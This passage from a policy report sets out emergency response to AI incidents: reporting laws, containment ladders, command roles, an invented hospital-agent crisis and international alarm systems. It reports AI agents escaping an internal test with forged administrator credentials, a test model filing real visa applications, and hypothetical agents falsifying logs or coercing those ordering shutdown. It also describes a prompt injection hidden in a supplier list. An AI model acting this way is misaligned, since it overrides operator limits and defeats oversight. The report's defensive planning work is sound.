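A shorter deadline would not help when a developer has noticed nothing, as with OpenAI for much of July, because each deadline runs from when the developer finds out. But the deadlines are also too long for incidents that people notice immediately. WannaCry stopped spreading within a day, so a report after 72 hours would have arrived after the spread had ended. If harm doubles every six hours, it doubles 12 times in 72 hours and grows about 4,000-fold.

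The California law also leaves out most near misses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer that regained control of a model before it hurt anyone would usually have nothing to report under that heading.

#### Why a report to a regulator is not a warning

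California's form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. New York's covers the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. To defend itself, a security team at another company would also need the server addresses, the method of entry, and the phone number of an engineer who could answer questions.

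The report also might not reach that team. California officials may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but they do not have to, and the law does not list other developers or likely victims as recipients. Before sending it, officials must give strong consideration to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary once a year. The law requires officials to review reports from developers but sets no time limit.

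These rules suit their purpose of letting the state learn about dangers and check on developers. Confidentiality probably makes the reports more candid. California also chose its recipient well, because the Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's disaster response and its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists the portal under the state's cybersecurity centre. New York's office belongs to a financial regulator, so it will need a reliable way to reach emergency staff at night.

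California's 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger comes closest to a warning, since the report goes to the police or another agency that can act. But the rule covers only danger of death or serious injury, so it would not apply to an agent stealing credentials from a model-hosting site.

### Ortega's proposal for an incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, comes closer to what responders need. Ortega modelled the scheme on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and chose these fields because a failure in any of them could kill thousands of people.

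Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not endanger national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, if a developer claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack a power station, and then found an amateur using it to do that, it would have to report the incident even if the attack failed. The duty officer would compare the event with a written claim instead of guessing whether it "could plausibly" lead to disaster, which is the test in an OECD definition.

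In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. Both sides name contact points in advance. The developer can call an emergency line or send a standard form to a mailbox, both staffed around the clock. The form covers what led to the incident, its effects and the developer's response. The agency then coordinates containment with companies and other parts of government. Afterwards it may investigate the cause, with access to the model, and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

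Ortega works through an invented case in which an attacker uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to electricity workers. The developer blocks the attacker and calls the emergency line six hours after discovering the scheme. The agency warns grid operators, checks that the attack has not yet happened and passes the attacker's internet addresses to the police. About three weeks later it starts to investigate, finds the jailbreak the attacker used and makes other developers test for it. Unlike under the state laws, grid operators hear about the danger on the first day.

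The 24-hour limit is normal in the industries Ortega compares. Nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report an accident immediately. Fast notice does not guarantee fast action. Aviation officials closed US airspace within about an hour of the first attack on 11 September 2001, but Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Officials in Pennsylvania had to work out what was happening inside a reactor, while air traffic controllers could order aircraft to land.

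Ortega acknowledges that the proposal has a weakness, because a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. To address this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The agency would need staff able to judge those cases, and Ortega doesn't say where they would come from or how much evidence is enough to "weaken" a claim.

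The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which escaped from an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models in internal use, and after July that looks like the most important extension. It would have required OpenAI to call the agency as soon as it knew that agents had left a sealed test, and one team knew in May.

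The developer in the invented case could also shorten the six hours it spends collecting details for the call by making a two-minute call first and sending the form later. If a regulator penalises early reports for being incomplete, developers will soon delay reporting until they have more details.

### The CISA playbook and the White House discussion

The federal government already has a voluntary process for reporting AI incidents that involve cybersecurity. In January 2025, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies that dates from 2021, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. Specialists from government and industry helped develop it through two exercises in 2024. Its checklists cover what a company should send, such as a description of the activity, the AI system involved, the indicators and the steps already taken. The playbook also describes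 CISA's response, which includes checking the information, combining it with other reports and alerting others at risk.

That is much closer to a warning than a regulator's form is. Hugging Face could have used it on 13 July to send the addresses in its logs to CISA, which could have asked AI developers whether any of the addresses belonged to their test systems. But the playbook deals with attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It does not cover problems such as a medical chatbot that begins to give dangerous advice. The scheme also depends on CISA having enough people to read what it receives, which the staff cuts have made harder.

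The White House's AI task force took up the same problem in November 2026. Its vice chair, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Constantin adds that OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of similar breakouts after the summer, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

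The group also discussed legal protection for infrastructure firms. That protection and the standards depend on each other, because a bank sees only the symptoms of an AI-powered attack and the developer may see only the cause. If developers report to one office and banks to another, somebody still has to compare the reports, which nobody did for OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Why companies stay silent

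A company that reports an incident gives its opponents a dated admission. After OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face hack, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company and later sued it over the hack. The state may have had good grounds, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that legal action followed disclosure. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its reporting section does not bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

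Competitors that share information about their products worry about antitrust law, which forbids companies to coordinate in ways that harm competition. A warning about stolen credentials should be legally safe, but an agreement among developers to withdraw similar models on the same day could look like collusion, even if they all feared the same flaw. Fear of embarrassment also discourages sharing, especially at companies that market their products as safe.

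The main American remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing signs of a cyberattack with each other and with the government. Before sharing, they must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. A company can still be sued for the security failure that let the attacker in.

Congress has passed short extensions of the act and has let it lapse several times in two years. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the act to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).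 The Trump administration has also asked for a multi-year renewal.

Senator Rand Paul, the committee chairman, has held up a long renewal by insisting that it include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats take over the committee next year, so the deadlock may ease. In the meantime, a company's lawyers cannot be sure from one day to the next that a warning will be protected, and unsure lawyers usually advise waiting.

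Even if the act were renewed permanently, it would leave out some AI emergencies, because it covers only threats to the security of computer systems. OpenAI could probably have relied on it to share the addresses its agents used. But a developer that learned its model had told someone how to grow a pathogen, or had given wrong drug doses in a thousand hospitals, probably could not rely on the act to share that information, because neither is a cyberattack.

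Congress could extend the protection to any warning about imminent severe harm from an AI system. The protection should cover only the warning, not liability for the harm, because otherwise a careless developer could escape liability by giving a warning first. Investigators could still subpoena the logs and victims could still sue, but nobody could use the warning itself as evidence.

Aviation has a model of a trusted intermediary. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA can do this because it has no power to punish pilots. For AI, the nearest equivalent is CAISI, which cannot fine anyone, although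 it would need a night shift and a rule against passing reports to prosecutors. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities but only sixth in cost-effectiveness, perhaps because such trust takes years to build.

Protection does little to get information from a company that prefers to keep quiet, so reporting deadlines still matter. They also give some protection to employees who speak up. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's reporting duties are legally binding, so the law protects staff who reveal that their employer has broken them.

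### Sharing early without arming attackers

A warning can also reach the wrong people. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

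Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The leak did harm by forcing hurried work on software that most of the web depends on, but it also gave the BBC and others a reason to protect themselves while they waited. One episode is not enough to show whether the early news did more good than harm, and the outcome might have been different if the flaw had been easier to exploit.

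The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose that each organisation that receives a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak is then:

1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of organisations

If each organisation that receives a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 organisations, about 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. A secret sent to every hospital in a country is effectively public, so the sender should plan for publication and have public advice ready.

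How widely responders should share a detail depends on what an attacker would gain from it. If an intrusion is under way, the intruder already knows its own methods, so sharing the network addresses it uses mostly helps defenders. Responders should send those addresses out within hours, as widely as they can. By contrast, instructions for a jailbreak or details of an unpatched flaw would give most readers an ability they did not have. Those should go first to the few people who can repair the problem, while everyone else gets only the protective step, such as "turn off the model's access to your network until further notice". That message reveals that something is wrong, but not how to exploit it.

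Security teams already mark messages with a traffic-light code. Red means only the named recipients may see the message, amber limits it to people who need it within the recipients' organisations and their clients, green allows sharing within a wider professional community, and clear means anyone may publish it. The code has no legal force and works because people who ignore it stop receiving messages. Each restricted warning should have a date when the restriction ends, so that people cannot keep it secret to avoid embarrassment after the fix is out.

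An AI agent that is still at large may also read the warning. An agent that behaved like OpenAI's did in July could find a public notice listing the accounts that responders were about to close. Responders can publish the signs of an intrusion but share their next containment step only by telephone.

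## Running the first 72 hours

Responders can often stop an AI system within minutes, but finding out why it failed can take weeks. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, therefore wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes this as a plan for what to do with the system while the cause is still unknown. A hospital's plan for its triage assistant might fit on half a page: "Turn off the assistant's access to patient records. Use the paper forms in the cupboard behind the desk. Keep every question and answer from the past 30 days. Call the supplier's night line. The chief nurse decides when the assistant comes back."

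The plan should initially assume an ordinary malfunction rather than an attack. In-Q-Tel studied 169 AI failures that the press reported between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% did not involve an attacker. The true share may be lower today, because the study ended before AI agents were common and victims often keep attacks out of the press.

A company that already has a plan for cyberattacks does not need a separate one for AI. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, advises adding an AI procedure to the existing plan, using the same leaders and choosing the crisis commander in the usual way. A familiar plan helps, but the procedures in it have to change. In an abstract for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, argued that every phase of a response needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous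 agent.

### Filling the roles

The four section chiefs and three officers already give the commander seven direct reports, the top of FEMA's range. An AI incident also needs an engineer from the developer, a technical adviser who does not work for the developer, and a lawyer. In the table, the engineer joins operations and the adviser joins planning. Logistics tracks costs, which matter little in the first three days, so the lawyer can take the finance chief's place and the commander still has seven direct reports.

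| Role | Job in an AI incident | Deputy on another continent? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets objectives, approves containment measures, fixes the time of the next decision | Yes, if the law lets someone abroad give the orders |
| Operations chief | Directs containment at the developer, cloud providers and affected customers | Yes |
| Developer's engineer (in operations) | Works the controls and explains what each one will do | Yes |
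| Planning chief | Keeps the evidence, the count of victims and a list of competing explanations; drafts the next plan | Yes |
| Independent technical adviser (in planning) | Checks the developer's account against the raw logs | Yes |
| Logistics chief | Finds phones, clean laptops, spare computing power and beds; tracks costs | No |
| Safety officer | Watches for harm that the containment itself causes | Yes |
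| Liaison officer | Talks to hospitals, banks, other developers and agencies | Yes |
| Public information officer | Drafts statements and looks out for false ones | Yes |
| Legal adviser | Identifies the legal basis for each order and the records the team must keep | No, but on call |

San Francisco, London and Singapore are eight hours apart in winter, so a team working nine to five in each city can cover the whole day. But the law may prevent some handoffs. Under the June export order, for example, a British deputy at Anthropic could not have accessed Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An American official also cannot hand a legal power to a foreign colleague, so the government needs its own night shift.

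The independent adviser is the hardest person to find. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports critics' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established incident response firms. A response firm can trace an intruder across a network, while a research group is better placed to judge whether a model's written reasoning shows a plan. A serious incident needs an adviser from each, with contracts and access arranged beforehand.

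### The steps in order

A commander can work through the same eight steps in any AI incident. The first four should take less than an hour.

1. Take command and log it. Announce who is in command and write down the time. From then on, one person records every decision, the reason for it and what the team knew when it decided.
2. Move to a channel that the AI system cannot read or disrupt, such as a telephone call on devices that have never joined the affected network. Switch off any AI note-taker, which may send its transcript to that network.
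3. Choose the mildest containment measure that is likely to stop the harm, and write down what the team expects to see if it works.
4. Preserve the logs, the model weights and anything that will soon disappear.
5. Warn the services that depend on the system, starting with those where people could die. Tell them what will stop, when, and what to use instead.
6. Set the time of the next decision and tell everyone, so that nobody has to guess when to send in new facts.
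7. Hand over before people tire. The outgoing commander explains the objective, the measures in force, the explanations still open and the next decision time, and the incoming commander repeats them back.
8. Stand down when the harm has stopped for an agreed period, the affected organisations have confirmed it, and every remaining task has an owner and a date. Standing down does not authorise a restart, which needs its own approval.

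Containing a system can destroy the evidence about it. Hengesbaugh lists records that may be lost quickly, such as prompts, outputs, an agent's memory and the history of the tools it used. Switching off a machine wipes whatever was only in its working memory. If responders don't have time to copy that memory first, they can often disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running instead.

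Investigators need an exact copy of the weights to test later what the model would have done, but that copy is one more dangerous model to guard. It should be kept on a disk with no network connection, under the control of two people, with a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check that the file has not changed.

Responders also can't assume that the logs are accurate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical agent that sends its operator falsified logs for weeks while it breaks into hospitals and utilities. According to CyberScoop, METR's president told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. A compromised monitor could therefore mislead everyone at once. The planning chief should compare the developer's logs with a record the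 agent could not have edited, such as the cloud provider's bills or a network company's traffic counts.

Colgan and colleagues write that a capable system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown. To guard against an imitated voice, a commander can distribute code words on paper and have anyone who receives a drastic order repeat it back over a second line.

### Choosing a containment measure

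Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an AI system that is out of control, from monitoring it to cutting off its electricity, and explain why each might fail. The table below adapts their list, starting with the least disruptive measures, and adds the side effects.

| Measure | Who can do it | Side effects | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider or customer | Other programs that share a key stop too, such as a hospital's feed of lab results or a bank's overnight payments | The agent holds keys that nobody knows about |
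| Pause internal runs | Developer | Lost research time, with few effects outside the company | The agent has left something running elsewhere |
| Restrict access, or turn off the model's tools | Developer | Nurses enter orders by hand; bank staff approve each payment | The harm comes from what the model tells people |
| Take the model offline | Developer | Hospitals go back to older software or paper; simpler fraud checks block more genuine cards | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
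| Disconnect the computing | Data-centre operator, network companies | Other customers in the building lose service, perhaps including hospital records and card payments | The operator refuses or does not answer, or one network path stays open |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | The same, and perhaps blackouts nearby | Backup generators keep the building running |

Responders can usually tell where to start from the type of harm. NSA (2026) gives three examples of what an agent may do outside its user's intent: reach systems it should not, move sensitive data out, or break into a machine. Responders can close the network route in the first case and revoke the keys to the data in the second. In the third, they should isolate the machine, because the agent may have collected other keys there.

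Many incidents will never need more than the lowest level of escalation. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice page failed to load. One engineer could handle that by blocking the test machines' access to outside websites and calling the department.

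Restricting a model's tools is often the most useful step for a public product, because customers keep part of the service. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a December 2025 NIST draft recommends deciding beforehand when to disable an AI system's autonomy. With autonomy disabled, a hospital's agent would suggest an order and a pharmacist would send it. If the trouble began with a new version, the developer can also return customers to the previous one. Before taking a model offline, the commander should call rival developers, since thousands of customers may switch to their models within the hour and overload them.

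Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who don't know how far an AI incident has spread could suspend whole systems unnecessarily. An up-to-date list of where each agent runs and which keys it holds makes a more limited shutdown possible. The list needs to exist before an emergency begins, and most organisations could draw one up in a quiet week.

If an agent looks for another way in whenever responders close one, the team should prepare several measures quietly and apply them together, for example by revoking every known key in the same minute. Escalating one step at a time is a mistake because the agent learns from each small measure what responders have found. If a measure fails and the agent has changed its route, the commander should skip ahead to stronger measures.

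The most drastic steps, such as cutting power, are the least dependable. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an AI system quickly, and that if companies refuse to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting power would also fail to stop an agent that can move to other machines faster than officials can find it. A commander counting on the power company should therefore focus in the first hours on the data-centre operator, who also controls the generators.

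### What official advice covers

The guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 consists of ten voluntary practices. The table lists all ten and shows when a commander would need each group.

| Stage | Practices | When a commander needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. | Before the incident |
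| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Before the incident, and again when checking whether containment has worked |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | The first hour |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. | Before any restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | From the first hour onward |

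Several of the detailed recommendations would have helped OpenAI. The agencies want developers to use machines once and discard them where possible, and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's agents used a shared server as a message board. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit weak settings frequently, and should write a control policy that pairs defined scenarios with responses, some of which software can enforce automatically.

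The agencies also define a near miss, an event that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This gives an engineer a reason to record a failed escape. They advise setting up a channel for reports from outsiders too. According to CyberScoop, they call for executives to hear the risks and be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That suits a restart, but a pause should not wait for an executive when the engineer on duty already has the authority to order it.

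The main gap for a commander is that the agencies leave a method for scoring the severity of incidents to future work, so two companies could rate the same escape differently. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force had taken a firmer line on reporting a week earlier, when it said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models.

In RAND's 2025 report on loss of control, Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They argued that firewalls and malware detection remain essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments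 track computing resources. They also recommended that developers write clear escalation rules, train staff to use them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

The July 2026 events support the warning about late detection, since OpenAI's agents had held forged administrator credentials for six days when the company's own alert sounded. The advice on containment is harder to use. Somani and colleagues call for more research on containment methods, a sign that nobody yet knows what would contain a system that was trying hard to escape. A plan for the first 72 hours can be fairly reliable for malfunctions and for agents like those of July. With a stronger adversary, the commander should assume that some measures will fail and watch for signs that they have.

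### An invented emergency, hour by hour

Suppose that a developer sells an AI agent that orders medicines for 600 hospitals. The agents also message one another to swap scarce drugs between hospitals. Just after midnight on a Sunday in January, three hospitals in Ohio report that the agent has cancelled orders for blood thinners. Nobody asked it to. (The company and all the numbers are invented.)

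Hour 0 is 1 p.m. in the developer's Singapore office. The engineer on duty takes command and starts a log and a phone call. The engineer turns the agent off at the three hospitals, copies its logs and schedules the next decision for an hour later.

By hour 1, a search of the logs has found false cancellations at 20 hospitals, up from five hospitals six hours earlier, so the number is doubling every three hours. The team bases this estimate on when each cancellation happened, because complaint times would mostly show when pharmacists happened to check. The company calls CISA and the health department, and they form a unified command.

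The number of hospitals could double four times during a 12-hour plan, from 20 to 320. It could reach about 50 in four hours, so the commanders choose four-hour operational periods. Much shorter periods would leave the section chiefs little time for anything except planning. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA gave a similar reason for haste on 30 November 2026, when it warned that AI attack tools let intruders use their existing methods faster and against more organisations.

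The planning chief writes down three possible causes: the update the company sent out on Thursday is faulty, someone has stolen the company's keys, or someone is feeding the agents false instructions. Replacing the keys takes minutes and disturbs nobody, so operations does that first. If theft is the cause, the false cancellations should stop after that.

At hour 4 the count is 40, as the team would expect if it had done nothing. A tired team could make its first mistake here by deciding that the new cases are left over from before the keys changed and waiting another four hours. By then about 100 hospitals would have the problem. The team could catch this mistake by checking the log, because many of the cancellations happened after the change.

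The commanders read the log correctly. They phone the hospitals so that each has a pharmacist ready to send orders by hand, then restrict all 600 agents to giving advice. At 5 p.m. in Singapore and 9 a.m. in London, command of the company's team passes to London.

By hour 12 there have been no false cancellations for nearly eight hours, but the safety officer has found that the containment is causing harm. Twenty-five small hospitals each have one pharmacist on duty and cannot keep up with the orders. The liaison officer persuades the wholesalers to extend Sunday's deadline. London hands over to San Francisco, and the operational periods lengthen to 12 hours.

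At hour 24, midnight on Sunday in Ohio, the team believes that Thursday's update caused the cancellations, which began two days after it. The earlier version is ready, and the hospitals want their agents back for Monday morning. This is the second point where the response could go wrong. Two of the 40 affected hospitals never installed the update, and the planning chief has listed this among the facts that don't fit. If the commanders restore the earlier version everywhere, the cancellations will start again within hours, in software that everyone thought was safe. Restoring it at ten hospitals first might reveal the same mistake with much less harm.

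The commanders are still waiting on Monday afternoon when the independent adviser finds hidden instructions in a wholesaler's product list for any agent that reads it to cancel orders and pass the instructions on. The agents were following an attacker's instructions, so under the federal definition this is mainly an attack. The FBI starts looking for the attacker, and the unified command stays in place to restore the service.

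By hour 72 the wholesaler has cleaned its list and the developer has blocked agents from acting on text in product lists. The agents have run at 20 hospitals for a day without a false cancellation, and an approver from outside the company has agreed that they can return in stages. All 40 hospitals have confirmed that they checked their orders. The commanders assign the remaining tasks, store the log and end the unified command.

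### Speaking to the public

In 1979 the company that ran the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and government officials gave conflicting accounts of the accident for two days. President Carter then sent Harold Denton of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who became the single source of information about the reactor, while Pennsylvania's governor spoke about evacuation. In an AI emergency, one technical expert from outside the developer should likewise explain the system, and one official should tell people what to do. The developer will have to write to its customers, but it should use the same facts and times.

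When the cause is unknown, the official should say so early and tell people what to do. In the invented case, a first statement at hour 4 could read: "An AI system that orders medicines for 600 hospitals has been cancelling some orders. We do not know why. It can no longer send or cancel orders, and pharmacists are doing that work by hand. Please keep your appointments and keep taking your medicine. We will speak again at 8 a.m. Eastern time, even if we have nothing new." The official should not guess at a cause or promise that patients are safe. If the official had first blamed Thursday's update and then corrected that the next day, every later statement would have been harder to believe.

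A false statement could do as much damage as a false order. On 9 January 2024 somebody took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and announced that the agency had approved new bitcoin funds. The price of bitcoin jumped, and about 15 minutes later the agency's chairman denied the news from his own account. In an AI emergency, a fake video might show the commander telling hospitals to reconnect, so hospitals could not treat a familiar face or voice as proof that a message was real.

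Agencies can prepare several defences against fake official messages. They can publish every statement on one web page whose address people already know, and have other bodies, such as state health departments and broadcasters, carry the same text. A false statement from a hijacked account will then conflict with the other sources. Hospitals and banks should treat any instruction to reconnect as false until they have confirmed it by calling a number they already hold. Agencies can also add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check, to notices that software reads automatically. Few people will check a signature themselves, so it cannot replace the other measures.

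The information officer should also draft a correction in advance, in case an alert turns out to be false. On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false alert of an incoming missile to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm.

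## Responding across borders

If the hospitals in the invented medicines case had been in Brazil, and the agent had run in a data centre in Ireland, nobody could have commanded the whole response. A government generally has authority only over people and machines on its own territory. The US government could have pressed the developer to act, the Irish government could have told the data centre to disconnect its machines, and the Brazilian government could have told hospitals to go back to paper, but none of them could have directed the others' officials. The US order of June 2026 did stop two models abroad, but only because their developer was American.

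Some international emergencies end without a commander. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and said the incident was not an attack. National agencies passed on the company's repair instructions, and each airline and hospital fixed its own machines, often by hand. This worked because the same repair suited everyone and no government had much reason to suspect another. In an AI emergency, different places might need different repairs, and governments might suspect one another.

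Governments can use contact points, agreed definitions, mutual aid and parallel action in place of command. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which about 80 countries have joined, already requires each member to keep a contact point available day and night, and lets one country ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days. Agreed definitions keep governments from spending the first hour of a call arguing about whether an incident has occurred. Under mutual aid, Britain's AI Security Institute could test a model for a country that has no such institute.

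Parallel action means that several governments take the same step at the same time, each under its own law. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated the police but did not command them. They had prepared for a long time, but in an AI emergency governments might have only a few hours.

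### Three alarm systems that already work

Governments have built international alarms for epidemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents.

| System | What triggers it | What it obliges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations, run by the World Health Organization (WHO) | A health event that is serious, unusual, or likely to spread or disrupt travel and trade (any two are enough) | The country notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event; WHO may then declare an emergency | WHO cannot enforce its advice |
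| EU blueprint for cyber crisis management (2025) | An incident too big for one member state, or with a significant impact on at least two | Very little, because it is a recommendation; a separate directive makes important firms send an early warning within 24 hours | It covers only computer networks |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | The country tells those at risk, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "forthwith" | The country that had the accident judges whether it qualifies |

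#### The health emergency of January 2020

Under the health regulations, governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) bases its immediate triggers for AI on that list. For other events, officials answer the questions summarised in the table. WHO can also act on rumours by asking a government to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to reply.

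On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials answered on 3 January. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called together a committee of outside experts on 22 and 23 January, but its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was an international emergency. They met again on 30 January, and he declared the emergency that day, when there were fewer than 100 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

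The declaration allowed WHO to issue recommendations, which governments could ignore. WHO advised against restricting travel and trade, and many countries restricted travel from China anyway. Many governments did little else until March, when WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the regulations at the time.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reported in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. The panel thought WHO should be able to declare an emergency as a precaution. But an earlier declaration would have gained only eight days, and governments lost most of February after the declaration was made. The more useful lesson for AI planners is to tie national action to the declaration. Each government could decide beforehand what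 it will do within a day of one, such as calling in duty staff and asking hospitals to check their AI suppliers.

In June 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, or is likely to. They also agreed that each country should name an authority to carry out the regulations. Some negotiators had wanted an early alert for events short of an emergency, but the final text did not include one. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in the United States, which had rejected them that July. They gave WHO no power to compel governments to act.

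#### The EU's cyber blueprint

EU governments adopted the current blueprint for managing cyber crises in June 2025, replacing one from 2017. It describes three levels of cooperation. Technical teams share indicators and fixes through a network of national response teams. The officials who manage cyber crises in each country meet through a second network, EU-CyCLONe, to agree on how serious the situation is and what ministers need to decide. Ministers and ambassadors can then use the EU's general crisis arrangements, which the country holding the Council's rotating presidency can activate.

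Each member state controls its own response, but the EU can offer help through a reserve of private security firms that it pays in advance to assist member states on request. A similar reserve for AI emergencies could keep independent model evaluators on the same kind of contract.

The blueprint would suit the response to an AI agent breaking into European networks, because the teams already know one another and the damage would look like any other cyber incident. It would be of little use if a chatbot had helped somebody make a pathogen. It also relies on EU law, EU money and decades of trust between neighbours. Governments that suspect one another of hacking could copy the three levels, but they would probably share much less information at each.

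#### Notification after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within months, governments negotiated a convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents, which took effect that October. It lists what the first messages should cover, including the time, the place, the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective steps taken. A companion treaty on assistance leaves the country that asks for help in overall control of that help on its own territory.

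The duty falls on the government even when a private company runs the plant, so the system works only if the company has told the government. The same would be true for AI. In July 2026, Washington could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew they had escaped.

The convention also leaves room for countries not to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that it was the source and no country notified the IAEA of an accident. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so it is arguable whether anyone had to. Other countries still knew that something had happened because the ruthenium drifted across borders and instruments could measure it. No comparable instrument detects an escaped AI agent, although cloud providers and site owners sometimes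 see its traffic. An AI convention would therefore need to let the victim's country start the process by asking another country for information, as WHO can, and it would need to set a deadline for the answer.

### China's emergency framework

China has put AI into its existing emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, trace that system to the early 2000s and describe the four phases set out in the country's Emergency Response Law. For AI, the phases could work like this:

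1. Prevention and preparedness: developers write down what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and set up a line to the authorities.
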